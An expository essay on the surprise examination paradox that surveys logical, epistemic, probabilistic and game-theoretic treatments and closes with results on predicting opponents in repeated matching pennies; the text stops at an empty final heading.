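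Marcoci (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, uses Ayer's card version to raise a different objection to Quine. Someone tells an audience that the ace of spades lies at a place in the pack where they will not be able to predict it as he turns the cards over one by one. The audience rules out the last card, then the one before it, and finally the whole pack. But they have checked the pack and cannot seriously doubt that the ace is there. With one card left, they cannot wonder whether it is the ace, whereas a student on Thursday night can wonder whether the teacher will give a test at all. Quine could still answer that the audience does not know the other half of the announcement, that they will be unable to predict the card. This answer would preserve his diagnosis, but he would have to give up the idea that a surprise on the last turn is possible.

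### Three assumptions about knowledge

Chow gives a two-day derivation that makes the dispute over what the students know easier to follow. The teacher announces that there will be a test on Monday or Tuesday. If it is on Monday, the students will not know this on Sunday night. If it is on Tuesday, they will not know this on Monday night, although they will know that there was no test on Monday. The derivation assumes that the students know whatever follows from what they know, that they know every truth of logic, and that they never know anything false.

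Suppose that the test is on Tuesday and that on Monday night the students still know that the announcement is true. They know that the test had to be on Monday or Tuesday and that it was not on Monday, so they know it is on Tuesday. But since they know that the announcement is true, it is true, which means they do not know that the test is on Tuesday. Therefore, if they still know on Monday night that the announcement is true, the test is not on Tuesday.

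The students can reach this conclusion on Sunday. If they also know on Sunday that they will still know the announcement on Monday night, they know that the test is not on Tuesday. They also know that the announcement is true, because nobody knows anything false, so they know that the test is on Monday or Tuesday. They therefore know on Sunday that it is on Monday. This contradicts the announcement, which rules out their knowing on Sunday about a Monday test. So the three assumptions cannot all be true if the students know that they will keep their knowledge.

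The derivation does not depend on why the test falls when it does. Philosophers disagree only about which assumption to drop. Quine drops the students' knowledge of the announcement. Crispin Wright and Aidan Sudbury argued in 1977 that the students know it on Sunday but can lose this knowledge during the week. If Thursday passes without a test, the announcement amounts to "there is a test tomorrow and you do not know it", which the students can no longer know. This account explains better than Quine's how the announcement can inform the students.

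David Kaplan and Richard Montague had shown in 1960 that such a contradiction arises even when most of the story is removed. Their version had a prisoner and a judge, and they reduced the number of possible days to zero. Restated for a class, the announcement then becomes "The class knows that this statement is false." If the statement is true, the class knows that it is false, and since nobody can know something false, it is false. The statement is therefore false. But the class can follow this proof, so it now knows that the statement is false, which makes the statement true.

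This contradiction, the paradox of the Knower, assumes only that whatever is known is true, that the class knows this, and that the class knows what it has proved from it. It doesn't involve a week, a test or a teacher. According to Marcoci, Kaplan and Montague concluded that a theory of knowledge must be wrong somewhere if it makes it impossible to announce a surprise test and then give it, because teachers do this. Not everyone accepts that the Knower belongs to the same puzzle as the surprise test. James Cargile thought it was the ancient liar paradox with knowledge added. Chow included it in his 1998 survey but later removed papers solely about it from his bibliography, because he had decided it was a distinct paradox.

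### Five students and a gold star

Wright and Sudbury's answer requires days to pass, and Sorensen built a version in which none do. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line. Each can see the backs of those ahead of him, so Art sees nobody and Eric sees the other four. The teacher shows them one gold star and four silver ones and puts a star on each back. She tells them that the student with the gold star must take a test, and that he will not know he is that student until they break formation.

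The students reason as the class did. Eric cannot have the gold star, because he would see four silver stars and know that his was gold. Don cannot have it either, because he would see three silver stars, remember that Eric had been ruled out, and know that his own was gold. The same reasoning rules out Carl, Bob and Art. Then they break formation, and Carl is surprised to find the gold star on his back.

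The students all get their information at a single moment, by looking, so none of them has to keep his knowledge from one day to the next. The case also defeats the answer of several logicians, who had denied that people who know something always know that they know it. In a version with only Art and Bob, Sorensen derives the contradiction without that principle. He needs only the assumption that Art knows that Bob knows the announcement, which is plausible because Bob heard it standing next to Art.

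Marcoci thinks the case is a little less decisive against Wright and Sudbury than it looks, because a student may look at the stars one after another, much as the class lives through the days. He thinks Charles Chihara has a stronger objection. Chihara imagined a teacher who guarantees that the students will never lose their knowledge. If the puzzle remains even with that guarantee, the loss of knowledge cannot explain it.

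### A date that nobody chose

Even without time and memory, the puzzle still has a teacher who decides where the gold star goes and who may want a surprise. Michael Scriven, who in 1951 wrote the first article devoted entirely to the paradox, drew a distinction that helps to remove her. In his example, a military commander tells his camp that a blackout exercise will take place next week, on a night that the participants cannot know beforehand. The commander may be giving what Scriven called an ordainment, a guarantee like a theatre's announcement of a performance date, or he may be making a statement, which is simply true or false.

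The announcement defeats itself as an ordainment, because on the last night it would guarantee both that the participants know the date and that they do not. Since they can draw no proper conclusion from it, a blackout on any night is one they did not know about, so the same words are true as a statement. Scriven wrote of the announcement's "suicide" as an ordainment and its "salvation as a statement".

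People who rely on an ordainment trust the speaker to arrange things as promised, which comes close to predicting her from her goal. But a statement can come from someone who arranges nothing, like the colleague who saw the die in the earlier example. Suppose a school secretary draws the day of the test from five slips in a hat. The caretaker, who has never been known to say anything false, sees the slip and tells the class that there will be a test next week and that the day will surprise them.

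As with the die, the students can still rule out Friday and then the other days, although the secretary avoided none of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a teacher who draws the slip herself is in a different position. Having promised a surprise, she cannot accept the draw if it comes out as Friday, so she must exclude Friday in advance. The students can foresee this, which gives her the same problem with Thursday. She excludes Friday because she wants to keep her promise, whereas in the caretaker's case Friday is ruled out because of what a truthful person would not have told the students.

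The problem does not depend on the teacher having a particular plan. Suppose his rule is to make the remark exactly when it will still be true after the class has heard it, and the class knows this rule. Among the days for which he would make the remark, one must be the latest. If the slip names that day, the class will know it by that morning, since the earlier days have passed and he would not have made the remark for a later one. The remark would then be false, so his rule required him to keep quiet.

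Silence does not help him either, at least if the class would not know how to interpret a remark he was never supposed to make. In that case the test would surprise them, so the remark would have been true and his rule required him to make it. Like the forecaster in the epidemic example, he has no stable policy because his words affect the people who hear them.

A defender of the goal diagnosis can reply that the students are still basing their prediction on someone's goals, but the caretaker's instead of the teacher's. They trust the caretaker because they think he wants to tell the truth and has nothing to gain by fooling them. If they thought he enjoyed practical jokes, they would not rule out Friday.

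The students' trust in the teacher may rest on his record instead. Perhaps he has told earlier classes two hundred things about the school, and all of them were true. An inductive reasoner can rely on that record without a theory of his motives, as she relies on a thermometer. She can then begin the elimination argument without predicting what anyone will do from their goals.

But the record would have to be of the right kind. Two hundred true remarks about lunch and broken windows are little evidence for a remark that can become false because the class believes it. Even a perfect record supports only a strong expectation that the test is not on Friday. It does not entitle the students to treat a Friday test as impossible and base four more steps on that result. If they do, they make the error Dietzfelbinger describes, treating something they trust as proved, although here they are trusting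 the teacher's record. The teacher's goal is therefore only one source of the misplaced certainty.

Marcoci discusses a case by Timothy Williamson in which the teacher makes no announcement and is not trying to surprise anyone. Pupils know that their teacher circles every examination date on a calendar in his office. From a distance they see that he has circled one date, and that it is not very near the end of term. They cannot see well enough to distinguish neighbouring dates, so if the examination were on the second-last day, they could not tell that it was not on the last. But they can tell that it is not on the last day, so it is not on the second-last either. By repeating this reasoning, they rule out the whole term. It is unclear whether this is the same puzzle, since it depends on blurred vision, and Marcoci admits that authors have left the relation between such variants to intuition.

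### More than one sound diagnosis

Chow thinks that most of the disagreement comes from a mistake about what it means to resolve a paradox. In his view, resolving one means stating the argument precisely and then finding the fault in it. The original story is vague, so there can be several precise versions, each reasonably faithful and each with its own fault. The argument fails in Fitch's version because the students must read the announcement as self-contradictory. In the version about knowledge, the students' assumptions cannot all be true. Chow holds that neither approach evades the problem, and that it is normally enough to show that a set of assumptions is inconsistent, without deciding which one to reject.

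By this standard, Dietzfelbinger's analysis can also be sound without making the others wrong. It shows a fault in one precise version of the students' argument. Showing that the paradox in general depends mainly on the teacher's rationality would take a further argument, and the caretaker and the calendar count against that claim.

Marcoci, drawing mostly on Wright and Sudbury, sets a higher standard for a solution. Among other things, the announcement must be able to come true, the students must be able to learn something from it, and the solution must work for every variation. Fitch's sentence fails because it can never be true. Quine's students don't learn what the teacher told them, and neither do Dietzfelbinger's, who learn nothing beyond the school's rules. Chow could answer that a solution doesn't have to cover every variation, because people can reasonably differ over whether a variation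 is still the same paradox.

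## Forecasting the exam from past exams and from the teacher's goal

A student deciding on Sunday night whether to study needs a probability that the exam will be on Monday, and an account of what he can prove or know does not give him one. He could estimate it from the dates of past exams, or by asking when a teacher who wants to surprise the class would hold this one.

### A student who knows only the record

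Suppose the teacher has given one exam a week for 100 weeks, 25 on each day from Monday to Thursday and none on a Friday. A student who knows only these invented counts can estimate probabilities with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count so that a day with no exams so far still has a small chance. The adjusted counts are 26 for each of the first four days and 1 for Friday, 105 in all. On Monday morning he gives an exam that day a probability of 26/105, about 0.25. Each day that passes without an exam drops out of the total, so the probability rises to 26/79 on Tuesday morning (0.33), 26/53 on Wednesday (0.49) and 26/27 on Thursday (0.96). If there has been no exam by Friday morning, he is certain it will be that day.

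An exam on Thursday would hardly surprise him, while on Wednesday he thinks one is about as likely as not. The students in the story rule out Wednesday because they have already ruled out Thursday. He has no reason to rule out Thursday, since the record contains 25 Thursday exams and he does not ask whether the teacher minds being predictable, so he does not rule out Wednesday either.

He would go further only after she had stopped giving exams on some day and the record reflected it. Suppose she notices that her Thursday exams surprise nobody and spreads all later ones evenly over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. After 84 such exams, his probability on a Wednesday morning reaches 2/3. Reaching 26/27 takes 2,028 such exams, or about fifty years at forty a year. Even a student who counted only the latest 100 exams would need about 100 weeks to catch up.

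The student can already act on these forecasts. With the stakes used earlier, studying is the better choice whenever the probability of an exam is above 0.2. His probability is above 0.2 for every morning, so he studies from Sunday night until the exam comes. If he had thought the five days equally likely, his probability for Monday would have been exactly 0.2, and on Sunday he would have been indifferent between studying and not studying.

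His confidence also falls at each step back from Friday. Wells, in *No Surprises*, predicts that people will likewise find the elimination argument less convincing as it goes on. He traces its early appeal to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of neglecting how likely something was to begin with. The invented record shows how a Thursday exam can be nearly certain by Thursday morning even though its chance, judged on Sunday, was only one in four. It doesn't test Wells's claim about psychology.

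### Accepting the announcement without certainty

So far this student has ignored the announcement. Kim and Vasudevan ask what he would have to believe in order to accept it. By their threshold for surprise, α, an exam surprises him if he gave a probability of at least α to there being no exam that day. He accepts the announcement if he gives a probability of at least β to there being a surprise exam. Both thresholds are above one half, and how high β should be depends on the context. For example, if a racing expert says that the favourite will win, a listener who needs a two-thirds chance to justify his bet should not count himself as accepting the claim unless he gives it at least that probability.

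He cannot set β at 1. A student who was certain of a surprise exam would stay certain whatever happened, because new evidence never lowers a probability of 1. If no exam had come by the end of Thursday, he would be certain of one on Friday, so a Friday exam could not surprise him. The elimination argument would then rule out each earlier day in turn, back to Monday.

The argument fails unless the student is certain there will be an exam, because a week without one gives him a reason to doubt the teacher. Kim and Vasudevan quote an example from the philosopher Hall. On Sunday, the student assigns a probability of 0.31 to each of the first three days, 0.062 to Thursday, 0.007 to Friday and 0.001 to no exam. If there has been no exam by Friday morning, only the last two possibilities remain, and the probability of no exam has risen to one in eight.

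How confident of a surprise can he be? In a term of N days, an exam can surprise him only if its probability that morning is at most 1 − α. Suppose he gives it exactly that probability every morning. The chance that all N days pass without an exam is then α^N, and every exam is a surprise, so his probability for a surprise exam is 1 − α^N. He cannot do better. If he gives some morning a higher probability, an exam then is no surprise, and if he gives it a lower one, he leaves more room for no exam at all. He can therefore accept the announcement only if

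β ≤ 1 − α^N.

If both thresholds are two thirds, two days are too few, because 1 − 4/9 is about 0.56. Three days are enough, since they allow him a confidence of 0.70, and five days allow 0.87. If both thresholds are 0.9, he needs 22 days.

In a two-day week, the student also has to seriously doubt that there will be an exam if he is to accept the announcement. Kim and Vasudevan prove that his probability for having any exam must be below three quarters. Suppose it is three quarters or more. If he gives Monday a probability of one half or more, a Monday exam is no surprise. If he gives Monday less than one half, he gives Tuesday more than a quarter and "no exam" at most a quarter, so once Monday passes without an exam, he expects one on Tuesday. Either way, an exam can surprise him on only one of the days, and he gives that day less than an even chance, so he can't accept the announcement.

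Longer weeks remove this difficulty, but a guaranteed exam is still harder to make surprising because it can't be a surprise on the last day. With a guaranteed exam, the formula has N − 1 in place of N. Pruss (2013) worked out this case for a teacher who wants to be 90 percent sure of a surprise. With five days, she must settle for "very mild surprise", counting an exam as a surprise even if the students gave it a 0.44 chance that morning. If the chance has to be 0.1 or less, she needs 23 days.

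The same check applies to the record-only student's odds. If surprise requires a two-thirds probability of no exam, only Monday and Tuesday qualify, and his probability for a surprise exam is 52/105, just under a half, so he cannot accept the announcement. If any probability above one half is enough, Wednesday also qualifies and the figure rises to 78/105, about 0.74. At the two-thirds standard, equal odds on five days give a slightly higher chance of surprise, 3/5, but that chance reaches two thirds only if the term has at least six days.

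Kim and Vasudevan also explain why the announcement seems to convey less about the date as the term gets longer. With both thresholds at three quarters, a student in a term of fewer than twelve days must depart from equal odds to accept the announcement. From twelve days on, he can accept it and keep equal odds, so he need not think the teacher has told him anything about when the exam will be. They compare him with an author who stands by every claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Each morning the student believes that there will be no exam that day, yet he expects one of these beliefs to be false.

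The student can therefore believe the teacher and still be surprised, which most of the logical diagnoses do not show. But this does not settle which of the many acceptable sets of odds he should adopt. Hall made Friday unlikely because a Friday exam would surprise the student only because the teacher had waited until he stopped trusting her. That would be sneaky, and he has no reason to think her sneaky. Kim and Vasudevan reply that the date might depend on the school's principal or a weighted coin, in which case nobody could accuse the teacher of deceit. They are right that the student can accept the announcement without a view of her motives. But he still needs some basis for choosing among the acceptable odds, and if he has no record of past exams, her motives are the obvious one.

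### Playing matching pennies over an exam

According to Chow, James Cargile was the first to mention game theory in this debate, in 1967. Sober's *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* models the exam as a game of matching pennies between a teacher who wants to surprise her students and students who want to avoid being surprised. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, describe the game over two days. On the first day, the teacher either gives the exam or holds it back, and the students either expect it or don't. The students win if they are right, and otherwise the teacher wins. If she held the exam back, they play again on the second day, when she has to give it.

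Suppose the students win a point each day for correctly predicting whether the exam will come, and lose a point for predicting wrongly. If there is no exam on Monday, they know it will come on Tuesday and win that day's point. Students who expect the exam on Monday therefore score 1 in total if it comes that day and 0 if it does not. Students who do not expect it on Monday score −1 if it comes and 2 if it does not. Let q be the chance that the teacher gives the exam on Monday. Expecting it then earns an average of q, and not expecting it earns 2 − 3q. These are equal when q is one half, so the teacher should choose Monday half the time. By the same calculation from her side, the students should expect a Monday exam three times in four, since otherwise she could gain by changing her odds.

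The students therefore predict a Monday exam more often than one happens. Sober distinguishes a prudential version of the problem, in which a prediction is an action that the students choose for its benefits, from an evidential version, in which they try to estimate the teacher's odds accurately. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla find it awkward that the students' predictions in the prudential version do not match what the teacher does. This mismatch is less awkward if predicting means preparing, since people can carry umbrellas on more days than it rains without being wrong about the weather.

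In the evidential version, the teacher chooses a set of odds and the students try to guess it. Sober concluded that both sides would settle on equal odds. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla disagree, because if the students win only by guessing her odds exactly, she can choose the odds themselves at random, and the chance of an exact match is zero. They add that the game is pointless because knowing her odds does not tell the students the day.

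That objection works against all-or-nothing guessing, but forecasters are usually judged less strictly. Suppose the students' score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the day of the exam. If the teacher's odds are uneven, the students can score better by giving more probability to the likelier days, so a teacher who wants them to score badly should choose equal odds. Sober's answer is therefore reasonable for students who make one forecast before the week begins.

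Sober argues that in both versions the teacher should give the last day, Friday, a probability above zero. If the students knew that she never used Friday, they would be certain of a Thursday exam whenever they reached Thursday morning without one. Giving Friday some probability keeps them uncertain on Thursday, but it means she sometimes gives a Friday exam that surprises nobody.

Dietzfelbinger objects only to treating it as proved that the teacher will avoid Friday. In Sober's game, even the prediction that she will avoid it is wrong. A teacher who wants as much surprise as possible over many weeks will sometimes give the exam on Friday, and a student who reasons carefully from the teacher's goal will expect her to.

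### One free evening in a five-day week

In a five-day version, an exam is certain and the student has only one free evening, so he can prepare for only one day. The teacher succeeds if the exam falls on a day the student hasn't prepared for.

If the teacher gives each day a probability of 1/5, any day the student picks has a 1/5 chance of being right, so she succeeds with probability 4/5. Waiting to see how the week goes does not help him, because he learns only that there has been no exam yet. A plan to prepare for Thursday if the week gets that far is the same as choosing Thursday. He can keep her from doing better than 4/5 by picking his own day with equal odds. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with the usual drawback that equal odds leave both indifferent between the days.

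If the teacher drops Friday and chooses among the other four days with equal probability, a student who knows this will predict the day correctly one time in four, so her chance of success falls to 3/4. In general, the student prepares for the most likely day, so her chance of success is one minus that day's probability. Her chance is highest when all five days are equally likely. If she followed the elimination argument and dropped one day after another, her chance would fall from 4/5 to 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and finally zero, when only Monday was left.

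Feige (2013) set a similar game as an exercise in *Algorithmic Game Theory*. In each of up to four rounds, the teacher chooses whether to give the exam and the student chooses whether to study, and the game ends as soon as either acts. The student wins if both act in the same round or if neither has acted by the end. The teacher wins if only one acts. Suppose the teacher would win with probability V if the game reached the next round, and that she gives the exam now with probability q. She wins with probability 1 − q if the student studies, and with probability q + (1 − q)V if he does not. The q that makes these equal gives her a 1/(2 − V) chance of winning. V is zero in the last round, so working backward, her chances with one, two, three and four rounds left are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The four rounds match Monday to Thursday, and a game in which nobody acts matches a week that reaches Friday.

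Equal odds are not best for every kind of surprise. In a comment on the web post *bounded surprise exam paradox*, students count as surprised unless they are certain. With equal odds, the teacher then fails to surprise them only when the exam falls on Friday, one week in five. Dropping Friday is worse, because students would then be certain of a Thursday exam, which happens one week in four. The comment concludes that the teacher should give Friday a tiny but nonzero chance. *new surprise exam solution* sets it at 1/100, so she can truthfully promise a surprise "with probability 99/100".

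That promise does little for a teacher who wants real surprise. If she divides the remaining 99/100 equally, a student who knows her odds gives a Thursday exam a probability of 0.96 on Thursday morning, about the same as the record-only student. He is not certain of an exam that day, but he expects it enough to have revised for it.

### What the announcement tells the students

In these games the students already know what the teacher wants, but Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla think the students learn it from her announcement. Many theories of conversation follow the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners understand speakers by assuming that they cooperate, for example by saying only what they believe to be true. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla doubt that this assumption suits a contest. Taken literally, the announcement means that the exam will certainly be a surprise, and no way of playing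 the game can guarantee that. So the students should ask why the teacher made the announcement instead of using it as a premise.

The teacher most likely prefers giving an exam that nobody expects to giving one that everybody expects, and has not noticed that telling the students so makes surprising them harder. She might also want them to doubt her, or she might have no exam in mind and just want them to think. If the first explanation is right, the students learn her preference and that it concerns next week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the practical effect as a change from plain ignorance to "action-guiding awareness of ignorance".

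Dietzfelbinger, by contrast, holds that the students learn nothing from the announcement. Both accounts can be right about different classes. A class that has known the teacher for years may already know that she likes surprises, but for a class that met her last week, the announcement is the best evidence of her goal. If the students instead hear from the caretaker who has seen the slip from the hat, they learn nothing from his remark about the wishes of anyone who chose the date.

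Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla analyze four games with two-day weeks. The games differ in whether the teacher must give an exam and whether the contest ends as soon as the students expect one. They conclude that in every game a surprise exam sometimes happens but is never guaranteed. So the story of the surprised class describes one possible outcome, and storytellers leave out the weeks in which the teacher waited until the last day.

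Their conclusion holds if a false alarm ends the contest. It does not hold in their game with a guaranteed exam if the students can expect one every day without penalty. They will then expect an exam both mornings, and the teacher cannot surprise them. For there to be a contest, false alarms must carry a penalty, such as each one using up an evening.

### The most surprising odds

A teacher might care how surprising the exam is, not only whether it is a surprise. Chow reports an unpublished idea of Karl Narveson's for a teacher who gives a quiz every week and wants the greatest average surprise. Narveson measured surprise by −log p, where p is the probability, on the morning of the quiz, that it will happen that day, given that it hasn't happened yet. A quiz that is certain to happen that day scores zero, and the score rises as p falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and learning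 how a fair coin landed gives about 0.69 nats of surprise.

The best odds come from working backward. A quiz on Friday is certain, so it scores zero. For an earlier morning, let q be the chance of a quiz that day and let s be the best average surprise available if the week goes on. The average from that morning is

q × (−log q) + (1 − q) × s.

A larger q makes a quiz that day more frequent but less surprising. The average is greatest where its derivative, −log q − 1 − s, is zero, so q = e^(−1−s). Putting this back into the formula gives a best average of s + q, so each extra day raises the best average by that day's q. On Thursday, s is zero and q is e^(−1), or 0.3679. On Wednesday, s is 0.3679, and the same calculation is repeated for each day back to Monday.

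| Day | Chance of a quiz that morning, if none so far | Best average surprise from then on (nats) | Chance as seen on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1620 | 0.982 | 0.1620 |
| Tuesday | 0.1974 | 0.820 | 0.1654 |
| Wednesday | 0.2546 | 0.623 | 0.1713 |
| Thursday | 0.3679 | 0.368 | 0.1844 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 0.3169 |

*Maximizing Surprise* (Borwein 2005) proves that no other odds do as well and that the best odds rise through the week, however many days it has. Friday is the most likely day, even though a Friday quiz surprises nobody, because the chance of a Friday quiz makes every earlier quiz less expected. On Thursday morning, it is the only thing that makes a quiz that day less expected.

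Narveson's odds give an average surprise of 0.982 nats, only slightly more than equal odds. Equal odds give (log 5 + log 4 + log 3 + log 2 + log 1)/5, or about 0.957. Dropping Friday makes a much bigger difference, lowering the average to 0.795 with equal odds on the other four days. Narveson's odds do badly against the student with one free evening. He would prepare for Friday every time and be right in almost a third of weeks, so the teacher's chance of catching him unprepared would be 0.68, compared with 0.80 under equal odds.

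A student who knows that the teacher wants a surprise therefore does not yet know what odds to expect. They depend on what she counts as a surprise:

| What the teacher wants | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students are not certain that morning | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.01 |
| Students give the exam at most a one-third chance that morning | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
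| The student has prepared for a different day | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The highest average surprise | 0.162 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.317 |

The first row is only an example, because an even smaller chance for Friday would serve that aim slightly better. The second row uses Pruss's method, which keeps the chance at the permitted maximum every morning until Friday. Friday's chance is above zero in all four rows.

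### Learning what the teacher wants

The record can help the student choose between these rows. If the teacher used equal odds, the chance that none of 100 exams fell on a Friday would be about two in ten billion. Narveson's odds make it even smaller. If the probability of a Friday exam is 1/100, the chance is about 37 percent. So the invented record is strong evidence against three of the four aims and fits the other quite well. A student can learn this without asking the teacher what she wants.

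Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, attributing beliefs and desires to it, and working out what it should do given them. For Dennett, the stance is justified by how well it predicts. On that view, "she wants us to be less than certain" is a hypothesis that an inductive reasoner can give more or less weight as forecasts based on it succeed or fail. Goal-based prediction would then be one of the patterns that induction can discover, not a rival to it.

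But the same record fits a more mundane hypothesis, that the teacher is never in school on Fridays and picks one of the other days at random. This hypothesis predicts the absence of Friday exams even better. The two hypotheses make different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose that holidays make ten later weeks end on Thursday, and that she gives no Thursday exam in any of them. The chance of this is (3/4)^10, or about 0.06, if she merely avoids Fridays. It is about 0.90 if she keeps the chance of an exam on the last day at 1/100, whichever day that is. Ten such weeks favour the goal hypothesis by about sixteen to one.

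The student who uses only the record and applies Laplace's rule to days of the week misses this. His Thursday count is still 26, so he keeps giving Thursday a quarter of the probability in short weeks. If he keeps a separate count for short weeks, he has to start it at zero. The hypothesis about the teacher's goal applies to both kinds of week, so a student who uses it learns faster from few cases.

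This student would have found the pattern without attributing a wish to anyone if he had counted how often the exam falls on the last day of the week. A defender of pure induction can therefore say that he was counting the wrong thing. But nothing in the counts gave him a reason to sort the days that way. The idea that the last day might matter came from thinking about what a teacher who wanted a surprise would avoid. Someone who learns the teacher's goal from past exams and then works out what it implies for a new kind of week uses induction to find the goal and goal-based prediction to forecast the exam.

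Relying on the goal alone also has a drawback. Some theorems in game theory specify what players must believe for a game to have its predicted outcome. *On the narrow epistemology of game-theoretic agents* (de Bruin 2009) objects that these theorems assume implausible ways of forming beliefs, in which players disregard information. A student who trusted the equal-odds solution and ignored the 100 exams would still give a Friday exam a probability of 1/5. If he picked one of the five days at random to use his free evening, he would be ready for the exam one time in five. The record-only student, who never wastes his free evening on Friday, would be ready one time in four.

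The two methods differ most in their reasoning when there are no past exams, even though they give the same forecast. For a new teacher's first exam, a student who knows nothing about her can use Laplace's rule, which starts with a count of zero for each of the five days, adds one to each, and gives every day a probability of 1/5. A student who thinks the teacher wants to catch him unprepared also arrives at 1/5 by reasoning from that goal.

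If the new teacher says instead that she wants everyone to have as much time to prepare as possible, the goal-based student moves most of his probability to Friday. Laplace's rule still gives Friday 1/5. The record-only student could make a similar forecast from the records of other teachers who said the same thing, if he had them. Perhaps most people's confidence in such forecasts rests on a lifetime of similar cases. But the record-only student would still need to decide that sorting teachers by what they say they want is a good method.

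## Whether players can learn to predict players who are learning about them

A student who learns from 100 past exams has an advantage if the teacher is not also learning from him. Suppose she starts recording which evenings he studies and picks exam dates accordingly. Each is then looking for a pattern that changes because the other is looking too. Economists usually study this problem in repeated matching pennies. Some of their theorems show that at least one player must forecast badly forever, while others show that both can learn to forecast well.

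### An opponent who can run the forecasting rule

The shortest argument that such learning can fail is in a footnote to Nachbar (1996), *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. Suppose the matcher uses a fixed rule to calculate, from the play so far, the probability p that her opponent will play heads. Her opponent knows the rule and works out p before each round. He then plays heads with certainty if p is one half or less, and tails with certainty if it is higher. The true probability of heads is therefore 1 or 0, and her forecast misses it by at least one half in every round.

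Logicians call this kind of construction, in which a player consults a rule and then does the opposite, a diagonal argument. It works however the matcher arrived at her rule. If she uses Laplace's rule from the exam example, she starts at 1/2 and he plays heads. She moves to 2/3 and he plays tails, which brings her back to 1/2. The record runs heads, tails, heads, tails, and her forecasts never pick up this simple pattern. If she switches to a rule that detects alternation, he runs the new rule and stops alternating.

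So no rule forecasts accurately against every possible opponent. In matching pennies, the opponent who defeats her rule is also playing sensibly, because he wins by playing tails when she expects heads. But he needs to know her rule and have enough computing power to run it and then take one more step. If she tries to run his program as well, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. The argument does not yet show that two players who see only each other's coins must fail to predict each other.

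It also concerns her forecasts, not her earnings. A matcher who ignores her forecasts and tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, however bad the forecasts are. This is because the opponent can't predict how the coin will land, even though he can work out her probabilities.

### Payoffs that the other player does not quite know

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar result without giving either player access to the other's rule. In their example, a woman and a man play matching pennies for treats. He buys her an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each knows their own tastes but not the other's.

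Over the first ten days he has alternated between tails and heads, so the pattern suggests tails next. If she forecasts tails, she will play tails for certain. If he is a good forecaster, he will expect that and play heads, making her forecast wrong. No pair of definite actions suits both players, so both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. A player who always takes the better action randomises only when the two actions are worth exactly the same.

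A small change to the payoffs shows how unlikely that is. Suppose the matcher values a win with heads at 1.03 instead of 1, and nothing else changes. If she forecasts that her opponent will play heads with probability p, she expects to earn 2.03p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails. The two are equal only if p is 200/403, or about 0.4963. Given her initial beliefs, her forecast depends only on the record. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible records, a little over a million, so her rule can produce at most that many forecasts. Even over all rounds, the possible forecasts could be listed one by one. If her payoff were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it would make her indifferent at any forecast on that list is zero.

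Both players therefore take a definite action in every round, and one of them loses. The loser must have given the side of the coin that the opponent showed a probability of about one half or less, since otherwise he or she would have played differently. The opponent was certain to show that side, so the loser's forecast was off by about one half or more. A cautious forecast of 0.5 doesn't avoid this error, because neither player chooses at random, and a confident forecast commits the player to an action that the opponent can exploit.

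This reasoning covers players who care only about the current round. A patient player might sacrifice a few rounds to test the other or to set a trap, and Foster and Young need a longer proof to cover such players:

1. Suppose there is some chance that both players learn to predict. Then at some point in some possible game, both are very likely to forecast accurately for the next m rounds, for any m one cares to name.
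2. From that point on, neither can expect to gain more than a tiny amount. Each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's winnings are almost exactly the other's losses.
3. Both must therefore randomise in each of those m rounds. If one were nearly certain to play heads, the other would foresee it and take a sure profit.
4. A player who randomises for m rounds must be indifferent between playing heads m times and playing tails m times, with the best possible play afterwards. When m is large, a higher payoff for heads always favours heads, so with the other payoffs held fixed at most one value gives indifference. The probability of drawing that value is zero.

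The theorem covers any finite two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives every action some probability. Before play begins, each payoff shifts once by an independent random draw from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. The players know the distribution, but each sees only his or her own payoffs. They play forever, observe every action, and maximise their expected discounted earnings, whatever the discount rate. They may forecast by any rule based solely on observed actions. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. "Learning to predict" means that the average squared gap between a player's forecasts and the other's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, so a player who has learned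 may still make occasional bad forecasts.

A corollary extends the result to every finite game if the shifts come from a normal distribution, but it shows only that failure has a positive probability. A normal distribution occasionally produces a shift large enough to turn even a game where the players' interests align into one where they conflict, so we can infer little from the corollary about ordinary games.

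The theorem applies equally to inductive reasoners and to people who forecast from an opponent's goals. It covers any rule that turns the record of play into a forecast, including predicting what an optimising opponent with unknown payoffs would do next. Foster and Young find that even beliefs that always use the correct distribution of the opponent's payoffs, given the play so far, stay wrong about almost every particular opponent. The matcher could forecast her opponent from his goals only if she knew them more precisely than she can learn by watching him.

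The weak point is the requirement that players optimise perfectly. With the payoff of 1.03 and a forecast of 0.5, heads earns the matcher 0.015 and tails earns nothing, so tossing a fair coin earns her 0.0075 less per round than playing heads. If both players were willing to give up that much, both could toss coins, forecast one half, and be right forever. Perfectly rational players refuse because they take every improvement, however small. But being willing to accept tiny losses does not give players a reason to start tossing coins.

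### A grain of truth

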